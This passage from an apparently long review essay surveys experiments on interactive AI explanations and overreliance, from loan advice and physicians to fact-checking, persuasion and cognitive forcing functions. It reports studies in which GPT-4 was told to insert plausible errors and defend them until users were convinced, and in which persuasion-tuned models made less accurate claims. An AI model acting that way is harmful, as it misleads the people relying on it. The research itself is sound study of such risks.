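| Kruschel and colleagues | Predicting bike rentals with a weak model | 42 | Assistant for questions about the model | Written questions and answers | No significant difference in understanding, error finding or prediction |
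| Ma and colleagues | Predicting graduate admissions | 99 | Discussion of disagreements | Feature attribution | Accuracy 60% v. 52%; wrong advice accepted 47% v. 65% |
| Churina and colleagues | Judging news claims | 421 | Guided exploration of evidence | Verdict with sources | Accuracy 83.5% v. 84.0%; no lasting benefit from either |
| Jaidka and colleagues | Judging captions on news photographs | About 2,100 | Five-step dialogue | Written fact-check | Ahead by about 0.06 standard deviations at first, not significant |

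Only Ma and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong advice, the measure on which the loan experiment's language-model chat did worst. The fact-checking systems were meant to supply correct answers, and following them was usually right, so an assistant that made people accept every verdict without thinking would have scored well in those experiments.

The loan and admissions results may differ because the conversations had different purposes. The loan chat answered questions about a recommendation, whereas the admissions system asked users for their own reasons and pointed out where the AI disagreed. But the admissions experiment also had a weaker AI and a different baseline. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that compares both kinds of chat with the same advice and uses a newer model than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1.

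### Fake reviews, physicians and investors

In *Interactive XAI and Appropriate Reliance*, Lomo and Singh (2025) set out to compare static visualizations with explanations given as dialogue, using hotel reviews, some of them fake. This comparison could settle part of the question. They expected dialogue to help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

In a follow-up, *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026) are more cautious. They propose that an interactive explanation can seem human and so persuade people unintentionally, and that people's reliance will depend on whether they think the system is trying to help them or to persuade them. The experiment has 100 participants, but the abstract reports no results. If the participants are split evenly between two groups, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is a little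 under 0.6 standard deviations, so it might miss a moderate effect even once completed.

There is less evidence on chat for medical decisions. Barbu and colleagues compared a chat system with a dashboard, but only five people with healthcare backgrounds took part, and they had no clear preference. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested a language model's answers, which came with citations, on 46 physicians. They were right 70.8% of the time unaided and 82.6% of the time with the model's answers.

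The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the answer. When they thought at least one did, RAIR was 77% and RSR was 35%. When they thought none did, RAIR was 34% and RSR was 92%. Discrimination (RAIR + RSR − 1) was 0.12 for answers they judged supported and 0.26 for those they judged unsupported. Physicians were more likely to accept both good and bad advice when they thought a citation supported it. Explanations had a similar association with acceptance in the loan experiment, but the physicians had no conversation about an explanation. The citations may not have caused the difference, since a physician who already believes an answer may be quicker to decide that its source supports it.

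*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of misconceptions that can lead people to sell in a panic or avoid the stock market altogether. The results suggest that what a language model is told to do in a conversation matters more than the conversation itself. Models told to correct a misconception produced lasting improvements. Discussion with models told only to discuss it helped no more than reflecting alone, and undirected conversations sometimes strengthened the mistaken belief. Corrections also worked less well when the model pitched its replies below the person's level of financial knowledge. These comparisons don't show whether a written correction at the right level would have worked as well as the conversation.

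## Why more engagement does not produce better judgement

In most of the experiments, people with an interactive explanation did more and spent longer, but they were seldom better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. This pattern has several possible causes, more than one of which may apply, and they call for different remedies. A short test might help people who overestimate what they have learned, but it would not help people who have no means of checking the advice.

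### Overestimating one's own understanding

Exploring an explanation could lead to overreliance if it creates an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand the model better than they do. They might then accept advice they would otherwise have questioned, because further checking seems unnecessary.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, examined whether people still feel they understand a model after being tested on it. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed the SHAP scores. Participants could sort the table, load other requests, or enter an invented request and see the prediction. Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after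 each stage.

| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, but the test results then lowered them to below their level before the explanations. On average, this group answered 2.7 of the eight questions correctly, compared with about 1.9 for guessing. The moderated group averaged 2.9 and had already become less confident while writing. Online participants spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed at that stage, so putting an explanation into words may correct the illusion only in people who make an effort.

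The test's strict scoring may have exaggerated the final drop. Six questions asked participants to place a predicted risk in one of five bands, and any answer outside the correct band counted as wrong. On average, answers were off by only a little more than one band.

Chromik and colleagues had no static group and didn't ask participants to act on the model's advice, so their experiment can't show whether interaction strengthens the illusion or whether the illusion causes overreliance. Other experiments had mixed results on the first question. Zhang and colleagues' hidden experts raised self-rated understanding more than reading did, but Mindlin and colleagues' question list didn't significantly affect those ratings.

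The main evidence that an illusion of understanding leads people to accept wrong advice is a correlation. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who felt that the explanations had helped them understand were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who trusted the AI from the start might both praise its explanations and follow its advice. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by testing a random half of the users on their understanding, with feedback, before they make any decisions. If this half then rated their understanding lower than the others did but accepted just as much wrong advice, the illusion would not be the main cause.

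### Persuasion by conversation

People may also accept wrong advice because the system's explanations are persuasive. A language model can produce fluent reasons for both correct and wrong recommendations, and users get more of these reasons with each question they ask. If so, people should accept more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, as they did in the loan experiment.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversation with a fixed message from the same model. Across three experiments with almost 77,000 UK adults, most participants talked with a language model that argued for a position on a political issue, while others read a 200-word message. On a 100-point scale of agreement with the position, messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 each shifted opinion by about 7 points, while conversations with the same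 models shifted it by 10 or slightly more. A month later, roughly 40% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so a longer message might have narrowed the gap. Personal tailoring seems to have mattered little, since giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, but it also made some models less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

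These models were instructed to persuade, and political opinions have no correct answer. An assistant that explains a loan recommendation has a different purpose, so the experiments show how persuasive conversation can be but not how persuasive explanatory chats usually are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversational AI was more persuasive than even elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

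Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions that have correct answers, although the explanations were static. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few could have solved the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

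| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (percentage points) | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4, so it also helped people tell them apart, widening the gap in acceptance by 10 points. The reasoning trace widened this gap as much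 as the two-sided arguments did. With about 200 judgements per group, the differences in the gap could also easily be due to chance. If the judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of two-sided arguments over no explanation is about −5 to +34 points.

The helpfulness ratings fit the persuasion account better. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. As in the loan experiment, though, people may call an explanation helpful because they already believe the answer.

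A chatbot's tone may also affect people's judgement. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The answer was wrong half the time, and participants could question the chatbot or look things up elsewhere. For some participants, the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases, which roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large (p = 0.057), which suggests that warmth made people more accepting in general. The evidence is weak, since the effect across all answers was smaller and not significant.

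### Choosing what to ask

Users of an interactive explanation choose which questions to ask. People who lean towards accepting a recommendation may ask only about the facts that support it, and so never see the evidence against it. Liu, Lai and Tan found that some what-if users put more weight on race and sex, which raised a similar worry about prior beliefs.

Yazan and colleagues recorded which websites people opened, so their experiment shows when people chose to check the chatbot's answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did. Whether they checked depended on the person and hardly at all on whether the answer was wrong. People who trusted chatbots checked less. Yazan and colleagues measured this trust after the task, so the task may have affected it, though they treat it as a prior attitude.

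People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with wrong answers about it, perhaps because they didn't question answers that sounded right. However, familiarity did not significantly reduce how often they looked at other websites, and the experiment did not record what they believed before they saw the chatbot's answer. It therefore can't show that they were seeking confirmation.

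Some people ask sceptical questions and still end up with the wrong answer. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4 to include plausible errors and defend them. They then had 77 people, recruited at two universities, do three tasks with it. One task was to rank 15 items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. A group of nine participants with high overreliance paused over the chatbot's ranking and then challenged it with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

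These people had noticed a possible error and weren't looking for confirmation, but they took their doubts to the system that had given the answer. A chatbot without instructions to defend its errors might have retracted them. Still, the case suggests that asking better questions is not enough if all the answers come from the same source. A stronger test would assign questions at random, including some whose answers would reveal a mistake. If people who saw those answers still accepted the wrong advice, their choice of questions could not be the main problem.

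### No means of checking the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people check the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall, even though finding the route may take a long time. Now suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Those phrases may be full of praise even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which was the original task.

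SHAP scores for a loan application are like those highlights, and interaction doesn't change this if every reply is about the model. A loan officer could ask twenty questions about how much weight the model gives income and credit history and still learn nothing that reveals a mistake in the recommendation.

An explanation can sometimes expose an obvious flaw in a model's reasoning, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps, because a model can make a wrong prediction for a sensible-looking reason or a right prediction for a bad reason. When the prediction is right but the reason is bad, people may reject good advice, and either way they have to solve the problem themselves.

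To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. None of the other 24 provided clear evidence that explanations produced such a gain. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they could see the results when they did so. It also matters that most of the unsuccessful explanations showed feature importance, often for tasks such as predicting recidivism, where the available facts don't determine the outcome.

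They also propose a test of their argument, in which an AI says which of three exits from a maze is closest. They predict that drawing the route to that exit won't help people much, because another exit might be closer, but that drawing the shortest route to all three will. If the single route helped just as much, that would be evidence against their argument.

Being able to check an answer may not be enough if checking is difficult. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict or give partly correct answers, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake the chatbot had made. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation's value depends on how much easier it makes checking.

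### Effort and fatigue

Using an interactive explanation takes effort. People who are tired or short of time may do this without much thought and then accept the advice, so how much they interact with it would be a poor measure of how carefully they were thinking.

Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying during their three tasks, and used software to group similar stretches of activity. They looked for patterns associated with how many of the planted errors remained in people's final work. While planning a trip, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute, sometimes edited the pasted text, and were more likely to start by reading the task closely.

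In the ranking task, people with high overreliance switched between the chatbot and their answer sheet three or four times in ten seconds, apparently copying its ranking one item at a time. People with low overreliance read the reply and then worked through the ranking alone. More contact with the chatbot was therefore associated with worse judgement, because much of it replaced thinking about the task.

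Some of these patterns are close to overreliance itself, because anyone who pastes a paragraph with a planted error into the final answer without editing it will score as overreliant. The links are also only correlations, and some patterns come from few people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could have produced the same behaviour.

If fatigue leads to overreliance, people should accept more wrong advice as a session goes on. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study became less likely to message the chatbot with each successive question, which the researchers attribute to fatigue, but they did not become more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Six questions may be too few for fatigue to affect judgement, and the hour-long sessions with the language-model chat in the loan experiment would have been a better test. Varying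 session length or the reward for accuracy would test this account more directly than activity logs can.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people to make them think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but had fewer. The simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a warning when the AI was uncertain. The forcing functions required others to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

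The analysis covers 199 people, and the table shows how they did at finding the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI on the cases the AI got wrong. Forcing functions also didn't raise overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain from the cases it got wrong. People seem to have become more sceptical of advice in general. Palod and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by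 Bo and colleagues, in which measures to reduce overreliance on language models did not improve appropriate reliance.

Users rated the system as significantly more complex with a forcing function than without one. They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but these differences were not significant. Trust and preference both correlated negatively with performance, so a designer who picked the version people liked best could easily pick one with which they performed worse.

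The loan experiment by He and colleagues used one of these forcing functions, since everyone had to decide first. Even so, people with explanations abandoned most of their right initial answers when the AI was wrong, so deciding first did not protect them enough.

A prompt can also ask people to examine a particular part of the advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Others answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but users considered the what-if questions more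 helpful. Combining the two did not improve on the questions about assumptions alone, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that it may do harm.

This result is relevant to what-if tools. One possible explanation is that imagining a different step keeps people's attention on how the plan works, whereas looking for assumptions leads them to ask whether the plan suits the task. However, people in the experiment had to reason about the changes themselves, while a what-if console calculates the result for them.

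### Arguing both sides

Two-sided explanations address persuasion by giving people reasons both to accept and to reject the advice. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw these explanations accepted wrong answers least often, without accepting fewer correct ones, though this pattern could be due to chance. On average, two-sided explanations helped most when people thought they might be able to solve the problem given more time. People who had no idea how to solve it did about as well with a summary of the model's reasoning as with a two-sided explanation.

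The drawback was again in how people felt about the help. They found two-sided explanations helpful less often than one-sided ones. Two-sided arguments also take longer to read and can argue strongly against a correct answer. The disappointing results of the evaluative chat in the loan experiment suggest that they may not work if people have to ask for them or see them next to a recommendation.

### The case for better tools and more use

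The failures might be due more to the experiments than to interaction. The chat systems may have been poor, the tasks may have left little to explain, or too few people may have used the tools.

Some evidence supports the first point. Hidden human experts helped people choose between image classifiers, and Ma and colleagues' deliberation system, which challenged users, made them less likely to accept wrong advice. Fok and Weld list five successes, two of which involved interactive explanations, and suggest that real applications may need interaction to let people check answers. But a more capable model is not necessarily a safer adviser. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones made more accurate claims but were also more persuasive.

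Easy tasks could explain a few null results. Kruschel and colleagues, for example, suspected that their bike-rental task prompted too few questions. But easy tasks can't explain the loan or recidivism results, where people made many mistakes and had plenty to gain from good help. A more plausible objection to those tasks is that nobody could have checked the answers, however good the tool was.

A more serious objection is that participants rarely used the interactive features. In Yan and colleagues' study, few students used the controls on the adjustable chart, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, most participants never sent the chatbot a message. In that experiment, those who sent more messages, or consulted other AI tools, gave more correct answers overall. This may be because careful people both engage more and answer more accurately, and the link with messages was not significant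 when the researchers analysed correct and wrong chatbot answers separately. The overall result is still a reason not to assume that engagement is useless.

But low use can explain only why a tool made no difference, not why people with explanations accepted more wrong advice in the loan experiment. Users of the dashboard and the scripted chat in that experiment had to look at explanations. To test whether the problem is low use or explanations that don't let people check the answer, an experiment could require a random half of its participants to use the tool and vary whether the explanation lets them verify the answer. If low use is the problem, requiring use should help people tell right advice from wrong with either kind of explanation. If Fok and Weld are right, it should help only when people can check the answer.
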